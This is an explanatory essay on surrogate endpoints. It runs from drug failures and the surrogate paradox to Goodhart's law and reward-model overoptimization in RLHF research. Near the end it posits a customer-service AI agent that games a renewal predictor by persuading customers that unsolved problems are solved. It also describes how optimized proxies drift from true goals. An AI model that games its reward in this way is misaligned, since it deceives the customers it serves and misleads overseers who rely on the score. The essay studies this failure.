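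Only the first interval excludes 1, and the estimate for copanlisib favors the drug, so the case against the class rests more on the pattern across trials than on any single result. Median progression-free survival was longer with the drug in each of the last three trials, at 13.3 months against 9.9 in DUO, 21.5 against 13.8 in CHRONOS-3 and 31.9 against 17.9 in UNITY-CLL. But median overall survival in DUO was 52.3 months with duvelisib and 63.3 in the control group, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022).

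The idelalisib evidence is the most persuasive, because the causes of death fit what the drug does. Healthy white blood cells also use the enzyme it blocks, so the drug weakens the immune system and can also make it attack the patient's gut, liver and lungs. In the three idelalisib trials, investigators attributed 40 of the 49 deaths in the drug groups to side effects, including 18 to infections. Many of these patients had early or slow-growing disease and might have lived for years without the drug. The sicker patients in the first leukaemia trial had more to gain, which may be why the drug helped them.

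The dose was probably too high as well. FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) criticizes developers for choosing doses at or near the maximum patients could tolerate. For idelalisib taken alone, the response levelled off at the approved dose while toxicity kept rising with exposure, and a lower dose might have worked about as well.

Investigators stopped the three idelalisib trials in March 2016, including the two confirmatory trials for the drug's lymphoma approvals. But those approvals stayed in place until February 2022, when the manufacturer withdrew them, citing trouble enrolling patients in a replacement trial. A tally of withdrawals by stated reason could easily count this one as "no trial conducted". In April 2022, the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future PI3K inhibitors should require randomized evidence,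 according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA's ODAC Votes for Requiring Randomized Data*.

In the commentary *Irreconcilable Differences*, FDA staff later described recent cancer trials in which early measures such as tumour shrinkage and progression-free survival did not track overall survival.

### Voxelotor

Voxelotor, sold as Oxbryta, treated sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder in which abnormal haemoglobin clumps together and bends red blood cells into rigid crescents. These cells break down early, causing anaemia, and block small vessels, causing sudden episodes of severe pain. Sickle haemoglobin clumps after releasing its oxygen. Voxelotor makes it hold oxygen more tightly, so the cells last longer and the haemoglobin level rises.

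The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in November 2019. In the main trial, haemoglobin rose by more than 1 g/dL within 24 weeks in 51% of patients on the approved dose and 7% of those on placebo. Pain crises were slightly less frequent on the drug, a difference that chance could explain. European regulators authorized the drug in February 2022.

Two later trials recorded more deaths than expected. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reports that in a trial of children at higher risk of stroke, 8 died on voxelotor and 2 on placebo. In a trial of patients with leg ulcers, 1 died on voxelotor in the first 12 weeks and none on placebo. All patients then took voxelotor for another 12 weeks, and 8 more died. Pain episodes were also more common on the drug in these trials.

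Pfizer withdrew voxelotor worldwide in September 2024, and the EMA suspended the drug's authorization the next day. In 2025 the agency confirmed the suspension because it could not find a way to reduce the risk or a group of patients for whom the benefit outweighed it.

The agency was much less definite about the cause. It called the mechanism unclear and noted that the earlier main trial had shown no such difference. Two registry studies had first suggested that patients had more pain episodes after starting the drug, but their final analysis did not confirm this. The death counts are also small. If voxelotor had no effect and the two groups of children were equal in size, at least eight of the ten deaths would still fall in the drug group about one time in eighteen. The later deaths in the ulcer trial happened when there was no placebo group for comparison, though only one patient had died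 on either treatment in the first 12 weeks. The evidence was enough to stop prescribing a drug whose only proven benefit was a laboratory reading, but it doesn't establish that voxelotor caused all of the extra deaths, or how it would have caused them.

Some people suspected before voxelotor was approved that an extra gram of haemoglobin gained with the drug could help a patient less than a gram gained in another way, because haemoglobin that binds oxygen tightly may release less of it to the tissues. A haemoglobin test measures the quantity in the blood and can't detect this difference. The trial in children, which the FDA had required as confirmation, used another surrogate as its main endpoint, the speed of blood flow in the brain's arteries. It revealed the deaths because it had a placebo group and ran long enough.

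### HIV: a surrogate that failed and one that worked

HIV destroys CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate the immune response, and people with few left are at high risk of AIDS. The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, credit the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia.

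The CD4 count was the obvious surrogate in HIV trials. Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, raised it and had sharply reduced deaths over a few months in patients with advanced disease. The Concorde trial tested whether people without symptoms should start the drug early. Between 1988 and 1991, it enrolled 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France and randomly assigned them to start zidovudine immediately or take a placebo until their disease advanced.

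In Concorde, the median CD4 count after three months had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. Survival at three years was 92% with immediate treatment and 94% with deferred treatment, a difference that chance could explain, and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died. The trial therefore showed neither benefit nor harm from immediate treatment. A likely reason is that HIV mutates fast and becomes resistant to a single drug, although the CD4 gap lasted for three years.

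By the mid-1990s laboratories could measure viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. In 1996 researchers who had followed infected men for years reported that viral load predicted AIDS and death better than the CD4 count. That March the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs, based on its effects on both measures.

The proof came from ACTG 320, a trial in which 1,156 patients took two older drugs with or without indinavir. In less than a year, 6% of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. Investigators stopped the trial in February 1997, after doctors had been prescribing indinavir for eleven months. The US death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. If the FDA had waited for this result, many of the people who started the new drugs in 1996 would have died before they could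 get them.

Viral load was a better surrogate mainly because the virus causes the loss of CD4 cells and the illnesses that follow, so a drug that stops it from multiplying acts on nearly everything that makes patients ill. Measuring viral load also shows when a drug is failing, because the virus rebounds once it becomes resistant. Researchers could also check, across trials of many drugs and combinations, that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load went with fewer cases of AIDS and fewer deaths. But viral load doesn't measure side effects, which can differ between two drugs that suppress HIV equally well.

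By Precision AQ's count, the FDA had converted 31 of 37 accelerated approvals for infectious diseases, many of them for HIV, to full approval, compared with 120 of 205 for cancer. Part of the gap reflects what the FDA accepts as confirmation. Once it trusted viral load, it let companies that had received approval based on 24 weeks of viral suppression convert that approval using 48-week data, and it no longer asked them to count deaths.

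CD4 counts remained useful. They rise when combination treatment suppresses the virus, and patients whose counts recover tend to live longer. But in a later trial, ESPRIT, investigators gave interleukin-2, a protein that makes CD4 cells multiply, to half of 4,111 patients who were already on HIV drugs. Those patients had about 160 more CD4 cells per microlitre than the others, over five times the gap in Concorde, but they developed serious HIV-related illness or died about as often.

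## How can a measure predict an outcome and still be a harmful target?

People with more CD4 cells tend to live longer, but interleukin-2 raised patients' CD4 counts in ESPRIT without protecting them. A doctor can forecast who will fall ill if the surrogate and the outcome are correlated among patients, but choosing a drug by its effect on the surrogate also requires that the change the drug makes in the surrogate bring a matching change in the outcome. Fleming and DeMets made this distinction in 1996 in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, candidate surrogates are usually good at showing which patients will do well, but less often good at showing which treatments work.

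### Where the surrogate sits in the disease

Fleming and DeMets drew a set of diagrams, with arrows for causes, to show how a surrogate can fail.

In the simplest case, the disease affects both the surrogate S and the outcome Y, but S has no effect on Y. The surrogate is then only a marker, so changing it with a drug does not help the patient. HDL cholesterol is probably such a marker, at least in part, since raising it with dalcetrapib did not help patients.

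A surrogate can also be only one of several causes of the outcome. If the drug acts only on that cause, patients benefit less than the surrogate suggests, perhaps too little to notice. The CD4 count may be an example, since losing CD4 cells makes people ill, but the virus probably also does damage that the count doesn't measure. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large AIDS trials. Treatment improved the CD4 count significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which it delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 in which it did not, so a significant CD4 improvement was almost no help in judging whether a drug worked in these trials.

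Third, a drug can affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Doctors once widely gave sodium fluoride to women with osteoporosis because it builds bone, although the FDA had not approved it for this use. In a four-year trial of 202 women, fluoride raised the mineral density of the lower spine by 35%. But the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A density scan measures a bone's mineral content, so it could not detect the brittleness.

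The early cholesterol drugs show the same pattern on a larger scale. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials in which treatment lowered cholesterol by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But the drugs' other effects cancelled out this benefit. Deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%.

Fleming and DeMets think unintended effects like these are usually the most plausible reason a surrogate fails. They call their own diagnoses speculation, because even afterwards nobody fully understands the disease or the drug. But their explanation makes sense for the lethal cases. If HDL is only a marker, or CD4 loss is only one cause among several, a drug that improves either measurement may be useless, but that alone doesn't explain why it would kill anyone.

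A surrogate can also make an effective drug look useless. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have white blood cells that swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers hoped that interferon-gamma would restore the killing, and they first planned a trial too short to measure anything else, but then redesigned it to count serious infections. Interferon-gamma cut the rate of infections by 70% and had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original trial would have led them to reject an effective treatment. Beta-blockers would likewise have been rejected if investigators had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths.

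Even when a drug's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate, the change in the surrogate can be too small or too brief to help patients. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets worried that this would happen with protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs, because viral load seemed to fall only briefly. The next year, the ACTG 320 trial found that adding the protease inhibitor indinavir to two other HIV drugs reduced progression to AIDS or death, as the fall in viral load had suggested.

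### An invented trial

These numbers are made up, but they resemble those in the arrhythmia trials. Without treatment, 40% of patients have few extra heartbeats, and 2% of them die within a year. The other 60% have frequent extra beats, and 6% of them die. The drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats to 90%. However, 6% of those patients die on the drug, as do 12% of the patients who still have frequent extra beats.

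Before the trial, a researcher builds an outcome predictor from the records of untreated patients. It predicts a 2% risk of death for anyone with few extra heartbeats and a 6% risk for anyone with frequent ones.

| Per 1,000 patients | Number | Deaths forecast | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, few extra beats | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Untreated, frequent extra beats | 600 | 36 | 36 |
| **Untreated, total** | **1,000** | **44** | **44** |
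| On the drug, few extra beats | 900 | 18 | 54 |
| On the drug, frequent extra beats | 100 | 6 | 12 |
| **On the drug, total** | **1,000** | **24** | **66** |

The predictor is exactly right about untreated patients, but it predicts that the drug will prevent 20 of every 44 deaths when the drug actually causes 22 more.

Extra beats also predict death among the patients on the drug, where those with frequent beats die twice as often as the rest.

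The result is 42 deaths higher than the forecast because patients on the drug die more often than untreated patients with the same number of beats. Their risk is 4 percentage points higher among the 900 with few beats, which adds 36 deaths, and 6 points higher among the other 100, which adds 6.

It is tempting to conclude that the drug saved 20 patients by suppressing their extra beats and killed 42 through an off-pathway effect. That may be what happened, but the table fits a very different explanation equally well. Suppose that extra beats do no harm at all and only indicate a damaged heart. Untreated, the patients fall into three groups:

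- 400 have few extra beats, and 8 of them die.
- 500 have frequent beats that the drug can suppress, and 28 of them die.
- 100 have frequent beats that the drug cannot suppress, and 8 of them die.

Suppose the drug raises everyone's risk of death by half. The patients with few beats on the drug are the first 400 plus the 500 whose beats it suppressed. Their deaths rise from 36 to 54, and deaths among the remaining 100 rise from 8 to 12, as in the table.

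A safer drug that suppressed extra beats could save 20 lives per 1,000 patients if the first explanation is true, but would save nobody if the second is. The trial's results cannot show which is true, however large the trial. Cardiologists faced the same uncertainty after CAST, where patients whose beats were hard to suppress turned out to have sicker hearts.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, starts from what a trial is for. He says that S is a surrogate for Y if a valid test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects Y. To make this usable, he requires that Y be independent of T given S:

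P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning whether the patient took the drug should not change our estimate of the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, or this requirement would be trivial. In trials that follow patients over time, the surrogate value at any time means the surrogate's whole history up to then.

If the criterion holds, the predictor's forecast for the drug is correct. The death rate on the drug is the average of the death rates at each value of S, weighted by the share of treated patients with that value. A predictor fitted on untreated patients already has the right death rates at each value, so only the shares need updating. In the invented trial, this calculation gives 900 × 2% + 100 × 6%, or 24 deaths.

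But the criterion fails in that trial. Among patients with few extra beats, 2% die without the drug and 6% die with it. Among those with frequent extra beats, 6% die without it and 12% die with it. To estimate a patient's risk of death, we need to know both the beat count and whether the patient is on the drug.

Few real surrogates are likely to meet the criterion exactly. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer, to compare screening programmes sooner. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that, after the diagnosis, screened and unscreened women die at the same rate. Meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet. For cancer drugs, he points out that tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate for survival if a treatment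 has life-threatening side effects. This seems to have happened with idelalisib.

Checking the criterion also requires outcome data from patients on the treatment. By the time investigators have enough data, they can usually measure the drug's effect on deaths directly.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the general problem the surrogate paradox. Their definition uses the average causal effect (ACE) of one variable on another. The ACE of a drug on survival is the share of patients who would survive if everyone took it, minus the share who would survive if nobody did. With S and Y coded so that higher values are better, the paradox occurs when

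ACE(T → S) > 0, ACE(S → Y) > 0 and ACE(T → Y) < 0.

In the invented trial, the drug raises the share of patients with few extra beats by 50 percentage points and lowers survival by 2.2 points. Whether the trial meets the middle condition depends on whether the extra beats themselves kill. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes a looser version that requires only a strong positive correlation between S and Y. The invented trial meets that version either way.

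Three conditions together rule out the paradox. Let f(s, t) be the average outcome among patients with surrogate value s and treatment t, where t is 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug.

1. The drug improves the surrogate. For every value s, at least as many treated as untreated patients have a surrogate better than s.
2. A better surrogate goes with a better outcome, so f(s, 0) never falls as s rises.
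3. At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones, so f(s, 1) ≥ f(s, 0).

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) gives the last two, which come from a 2011 paper by Wu and colleagues. The proof starts with the average outcome of the treated patients and changes it in two steps. The first step replaces each treated patient's outcome with the average outcome of untreated patients who have the same surrogate value. By condition 3, this cannot raise the average. The second step replaces the treated patients' surrogate values with the untreated patients' values. By conditions 1 and 2, this cannot raise the average either. The result is the average outcome of the untreated patients, so the treated patients must have done at least as well on average.

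The invented drug meets the first two conditions but not the third, because patients on the drug die more often at either level of extra beats.

A drug can violate the third condition and still help. If the invented drug added 1 percentage point to the risk of death at each level of extra beats, 34 patients per 1,000 would die, still fewer than 44. The drug would cause net harm only if it added more than the 20 deaths per 1,000 that the change in the surrogate appears to prevent.

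### Two routes that need no side effect

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions to ask about a surrogate, based on VanderWeele's work. The first is whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the examples so far. The second is whether S and Y are associated only because something else affects both. The third is whether the treatment changes S in different people from those whom S protects. If the answer to the second or third question is yes, a treatment can do harm even if none of its effects bypass S.

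A measure can predict an outcome because the two share a cause. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example from streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. A company that doesn't measure free time will overestimate how much extra viewing increases retention.

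The error can even reverse the sign. Suppose 1,000 subscribers are split evenly between people with plenty of free time and busy people. 80% of those with free time watch a lot, compared with 20% of the busy ones. Among subscribers with free time, 90% of heavy viewers and 92% of light viewers renew. Among busy subscribers, 60% of heavy viewers and 62% of light viewers renew. Watching a lot therefore makes people in both groups slightly less likely to renew, perhaps because they run out of things to watch.

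The company sees only the totals, which show that 84% of heavy viewers and 68% of light viewers renew. It adds a feature that turns everyone into a heavy viewer, and its predictor forecasts that renewals will rise from 760 to 840, but they fall to 750. Watching more makes nobody more likely to renew. Heavy viewers renew more often only because they have more free time.

This case fits VanderWeele's version of the paradox but not the stricter version from Chen, Geng and Jia, because viewing makes renewal less likely. In their version, improving the surrogate S helps people on average.

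*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example of a hypothetical antiarrhythmic drug that affects survival only by changing the patient's heart rhythm. There are two kinds of patients, and nobody can tell which kind a patient is.

| | 300 patients who depend on a controlled rhythm | 700 patients who hardly need one |
|---|---|---|
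| Rhythm controlled without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Rhythm controlled on the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survive if the rhythm is controlled | 98% | 99% |
| Survive if it is not | 0% | 98% |

Among all 1,000 patients, the drug raises the share with a controlled rhythm by 62 percentage points. Controlling the rhythm raises survival by 30 points on average. Simply multiplying the two effects gives an estimate of about 187 lives saved.

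Instead, the drug causes a net 49 deaths. Among the 700 patients who hardly need a controlled rhythm, it controls the rhythm in 679 more and saves about 7 of them. Among the 300 who depend on a controlled rhythm, it leaves 57 more without control, and about 56 of those die. Almost all the improvement in the surrogate occurs in patients who gain very little from it, while the surrogate gets worse in patients whose survival depends on it.

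The numbers are extreme, but the same pattern can occur in ordinary settings. Bibaut and colleagues describe a streaming feature that makes loyal subscribers watch much more but slightly discourages those already close to leaving, so average viewing rises while retention falls.

The example also shows a weakness in comparing patients with the same surrogate value. Without the drug, nearly all the patients with an uncontrolled rhythm are of the kind that hardly needs control, and 97% of them survive. With the drug, 70 patients still have an uncontrolled rhythm, but 63 of them depend on control, so only 10% survive. The drug affects survival only through rhythm, yet Prentice's criterion fails badly because the patients with an uncontrolled rhythm are mostly of a different kind when the drug is given. A failure of the criterion therefore does not prove that a drug has an off-pathway effect.

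A predictor fitted on the untreated patients would be useless for another reason. Among those patients, 98% of those with a controlled rhythm survive, compared with 97% of those with an uncontrolled one, so the predictor would forecast about 980 survivors on the drug and 974 without it. Only 925 patients on the drug actually survive.

### Harm hidden behind a good average

These definitions all concern averages. Ma and colleagues ask what can happen to individual patients when the averages look favorable. They construct a population in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the treatment raises the average chance of a good outcome by 3 percentage points.

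In that population, 23.5% of patients would have done well without the treatment and do badly with it. Another 26.5% are helped, for a net gain of 3 points. Prentice's criterion holds exactly, because patients with the better surrogate value have a 75% chance of a good outcome and the others a 50% chance, whether or not they take the treatment. Even a trial that measured every patient's outcome would not reveal the harm.

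The example works because the treatment's off-pathway effects harm some patients and help others, and these effects cancel out within each level of the surrogate. Warfarin, a blood thinner, carries this sort of risk. It prevents many strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, but some patients bleed severely and a few die of it.

Ma and colleagues prove that harm of this kind cannot occur if the surrogate has only two values and the treatment affects the outcome only through it, but that it can occur if the surrogate has three values.

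A trial can only set limits on the number of patients a drug harms, because each patient's outcome is seen either with the drug or without it, never both. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider the different ways in which patients' treated and untreated results could be paired, and choose the use of the surrogate that does best under the least favourable pairing. When the data can't rule out a harmful mismatch, their method gives the surrogate a weight close to zero. This is safer, but it discards some surrogates that would have worked.

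### Conditions that data can check

Chen, Geng and Jia's conditions for avoiding the paradox involved the unmeasured common cause, so researchers could not test them. Yin and colleagues replaced them with a condition on quantities that researchers can estimate. Yin and colleagues first assume that the treatment affects Y only through S, then extend the method to treatments that also affect Y in other ways. To use the method, researchers need outcomes from earlier untreated patients, surrogate readings from the new trial, and an estimate of how much S affects Y.

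To rule out harm, the surrogate's positive effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold. If each is simply good or poor, one sufficient threshold is the share of treated patients who still have a poor surrogate, plus the share of untreated patients who have both a good surrogate and a good outcome.

In the invented trial these shares are 10% and 39.2%, so reducing extra beats would have to raise survival by more than 49 percentage points. That is impossible, because 56.4% of the untreated patients survive despite having frequent extra beats, leaving at most 43.6 points to gain. The test is demanding because it has to allow for every mixture of hidden patient types that fits the data, including ones like Chen, Geng and Jia's. Yin and colleagues show that when the condition fails, at least one such mixture produces the paradox, so no analysis of the same data could rule it out.

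Researchers can also test the three conditions on f(s, t) in a finished trial. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, cite such tests, including one that Hsiao helped develop, but call the answer "arguably, irrelevant". Investigators who have measured both S and Y already know whether the paradox occurred in that trial, but they need to know whether it will occur in the next one, where only S is available.

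Hsiao and Parast therefore estimate a probability of harm. They use several finished trials to learn how the relation between S and Y varies from one trial to another, simulate outcomes for the new trial with similar variation, and count how often the treatment is harmful in the simulations. The estimate depends on the assumption that the new trial differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other. That assumption could easily be false for a drug that works in a new way.

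### Accurate on the past, wrong about the new treatment

Prentice made the same point when he defined a surrogate. He wrote that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare cholesterol drugs. Smoking histories might show which anti-smoking classes will prevent more lung cancer, but they can't show whether a preventive pill works. Evidence that a surrogate works for one set of treatments doesn't carry over to a treatment that changes the surrogate by another route.

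The usual check on a predictor doesn't catch this problem. Developers fit the predictor on some past cases and measure its accuracy on others they held back, but the held-back cases came from the same conditions. In the invented trial, a predictor fitted on 100,000 untreated patients and checked on a million more would get perfect scores, yet it would forecast 24 deaths per 1,000 on the drug, where 66 occur. More records of untreated patients would make the estimate of f(s, 0) more precise but provide no information about f(s, 1).

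The subscription company in the customer-service example is in the same position. Its predictor was trained on conversations in which staff had mostly solved the problem, and it learned that customers whose complaints ended in a solution tended to stay. Suppose the new agent learns to get customers to agree that a problem is solved when it isn't. The predictor scores those conversations as it would the old ones, perhaps at 0.82, but its training data include almost no customers who were talked into agreeing, so they provide little evidence of how many such customers leave.

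## What does strong optimization add to the problem?

Training steers the subscription company's agent towards conversations that the predictor scores highly. Optimization pressure is how far a search or training process has moved towards whatever scores highest. More pressure can help or harm, depending on what raises the score.

### A model of selection

Suppose a developer can choose among many policies, each of which raises the surrogate by s = u + v. Here u comes from changes that improve the outcome by the same amount, such as solving customers' problems. The rest, v, comes from changes that lower the outcome by c per unit of v, such as talking customers into agreeing that a problem is solved. The true gain is u − cv.

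Let u and v be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance. The developer sees only s. On average, half of it comes from each part, so

E[true gain | s] = s/2 − c(s/2) = s(1 − c)/2.

The table shows average results when u and v each have a standard deviation of 1 and the developer picks the highest scorer. If c is 0.5, the true gain is a quarter of the measured gain. If c is 1.5, the outcome gets worse by a quarter of the measured gain.

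| Candidates tried | Measured gain of the winner | True gain if c = 0.5 | True gain if c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | +1.7 | −1.7 |

In this model, harder selection makes an existing gain or loss larger but never turns a gain into a loss. A developer who measured the true outcome for a few dozen winners of small searches would have a fair chance of learning whether selection produces a gain or a loss before running a large search.

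A gain can turn into a loss only through something the model leaves out, such as a change in the mix of routes. Suppose c is 1.5 and u cannot exceed 3, because a company can solve only so many complaints. A policy that scores 2 might get 1.5 from u and 0.5 from v, for a true gain of 0.75. A policy that scores 6 must get at least 3 from v, so its true result is −1.5 at best.

The relation between surrogate and outcome can also curve, as it must for blood pressure, because zero blood pressure is fatal. Alternatively, v can be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score then almost always comes from an extreme v, while u stays near its average, so the true result approaches −cs. As the score rises, even a small c eventually produces a large loss.

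### Goodhart's law and the drug cases

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms behind this effect. They argue that these mechanisms matter more the more strongly a proxy (a stand-in measure) is optimized, which makes them especially important for AI.

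The regressional variant is the mildest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems in AI, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate will usually be a worse player than their height suggests. A coach who knows how imperfect the correlation is can lower expectations accordingly. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because optimization moves into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the other two variants. In the causal variant, intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal, and in the adversarial variant, somebody games the proxy.

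The drug cases fit these categories only roughly.

| Variant | Closest drug case | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Extra heartbeats became less frequent on placebo in the pilot study for CAST | The investigators had selected patients by a high reading, not drugs, and noise of this kind leads to disappointment, not deaths |
| Extremal | Higher haemoglobin targets led to more cardiovascular events in kidney patients | The higher target was a normal level for a healthy person, and patients also received far more of the drug |
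| Causal | Dalcetrapib and niacin raised HDL without preventing heart attacks | This explains a useless drug, but not the extra deaths on torcetrapib |
| Adversarial | A company picks an endpoint or a comparison that favours its drug | The company does the gaming, not the molecule |

Flecainide and encainide don't fit any of the variants well. Suppressing extra beats may have been worthless, which would be the causal variant, but the drugs killed patients through some other effect on the heart. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal variant further by the underlying relationships, and an off-pathway effect probably belongs there. Such an effect can do harm without strong optimization. Each lethal drug was one of a handful of candidates, and patients died at the doses doctors ordinarily used. In the selection model, these drugs had c above 1, or a large v, from the start.

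### The 2022 experiments

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on that model. The reward model stands in for human judgments, which are expensive to collect, much as a surrogate endpoint stands in for survival, which takes a long time to measure.

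Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, optimized a language model against each, and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

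The researchers optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generated n answers and the researchers kept the one the small reward model scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself.

To measure how far the optimized policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

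where the sum runs over all possible answers x. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. If a policy used to choose equally between two replies and now picks one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

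With d as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gain. For best-of-n with α = 2 and β = 0.5, the gain is 1.5 at d = 1, peaks at 2 when d = 2, falls back to 1.5 at d = 3 and is gone at d = 4. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and raising the measured reward past it is called overoptimization. The gain returns to zero when choosing the best of about 24 million answers, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than the untrained model's.

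Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

The selection model shows that independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce a peak, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For example, if longer answers were better in the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Because the gold model is not a person, this design can't measure the harm that comes from people preferring answers that only look right.

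### What later work kept and changed

A rise and then a fall in true reward was common but not inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In each world they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies that were closer to it or further from it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 runs.

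Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. In the environments they study, the set of behaviours a policy can achieve forms a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then along that face. At first the true reward usually improves too. But if the proxy's and true reward's directions differ by more than a critical angle, training ends at a corner where the proxy reward is high but the true reward has fallen. They derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall.

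*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later redefined the problem relative to a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Under its definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if optimizing it leaves the true reward below the base policy's. This is very close to the looser version of the surrogate paradox, with the base policy in place of the placebo group. The researchers found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, higher average speed was correlated with shorter commutes when cars drove normally, but the correlation broke down when the researchers trained a policy to maximize speed.

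### When must a proxy fail?

If a proxy differs from the true value by at most ε for every policy training could reach, then maximizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best of those policies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives a short proof. The best policy's proxy score is at most ε below its true value. The policy with the highest proxy score scores at least as high, and its true value is at most ε below its score. So if a predictor of renewal rates were never wrong by more than 3 percentage points for any policy, maximizing its prediction would give a renewal rate at most 6 points below the best achievable. But a developer normally knows only the predictor's average error on past conversations, which doesn't limit its error on the policies that training goes on to find.

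In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled a world with several valuable features, where limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a proxy that counts only some of those features. They proved that maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on the omitted features could raise the proxy instead.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two features, x and y, where the true value is x + y and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best total is about 6.64, with x and y equal. Maximizing x alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That lowers the total for anyone who starts at (3, 3), where it is 6, and raises it slightly for anyone who starts at (2, 2), where it is 4.

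Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which optimizing the proxy eventually does unlimited damage. Roughly, the feasible states above any given level of value cannot extend forever in any direction. Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because harm follows only if the neglected feature can fall far enough. The condition can hold in the example above, where someone starting at (2, 2) ends up better off. Neth also argues that it is too strong, because it rules out any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies plainly fail in such cases.

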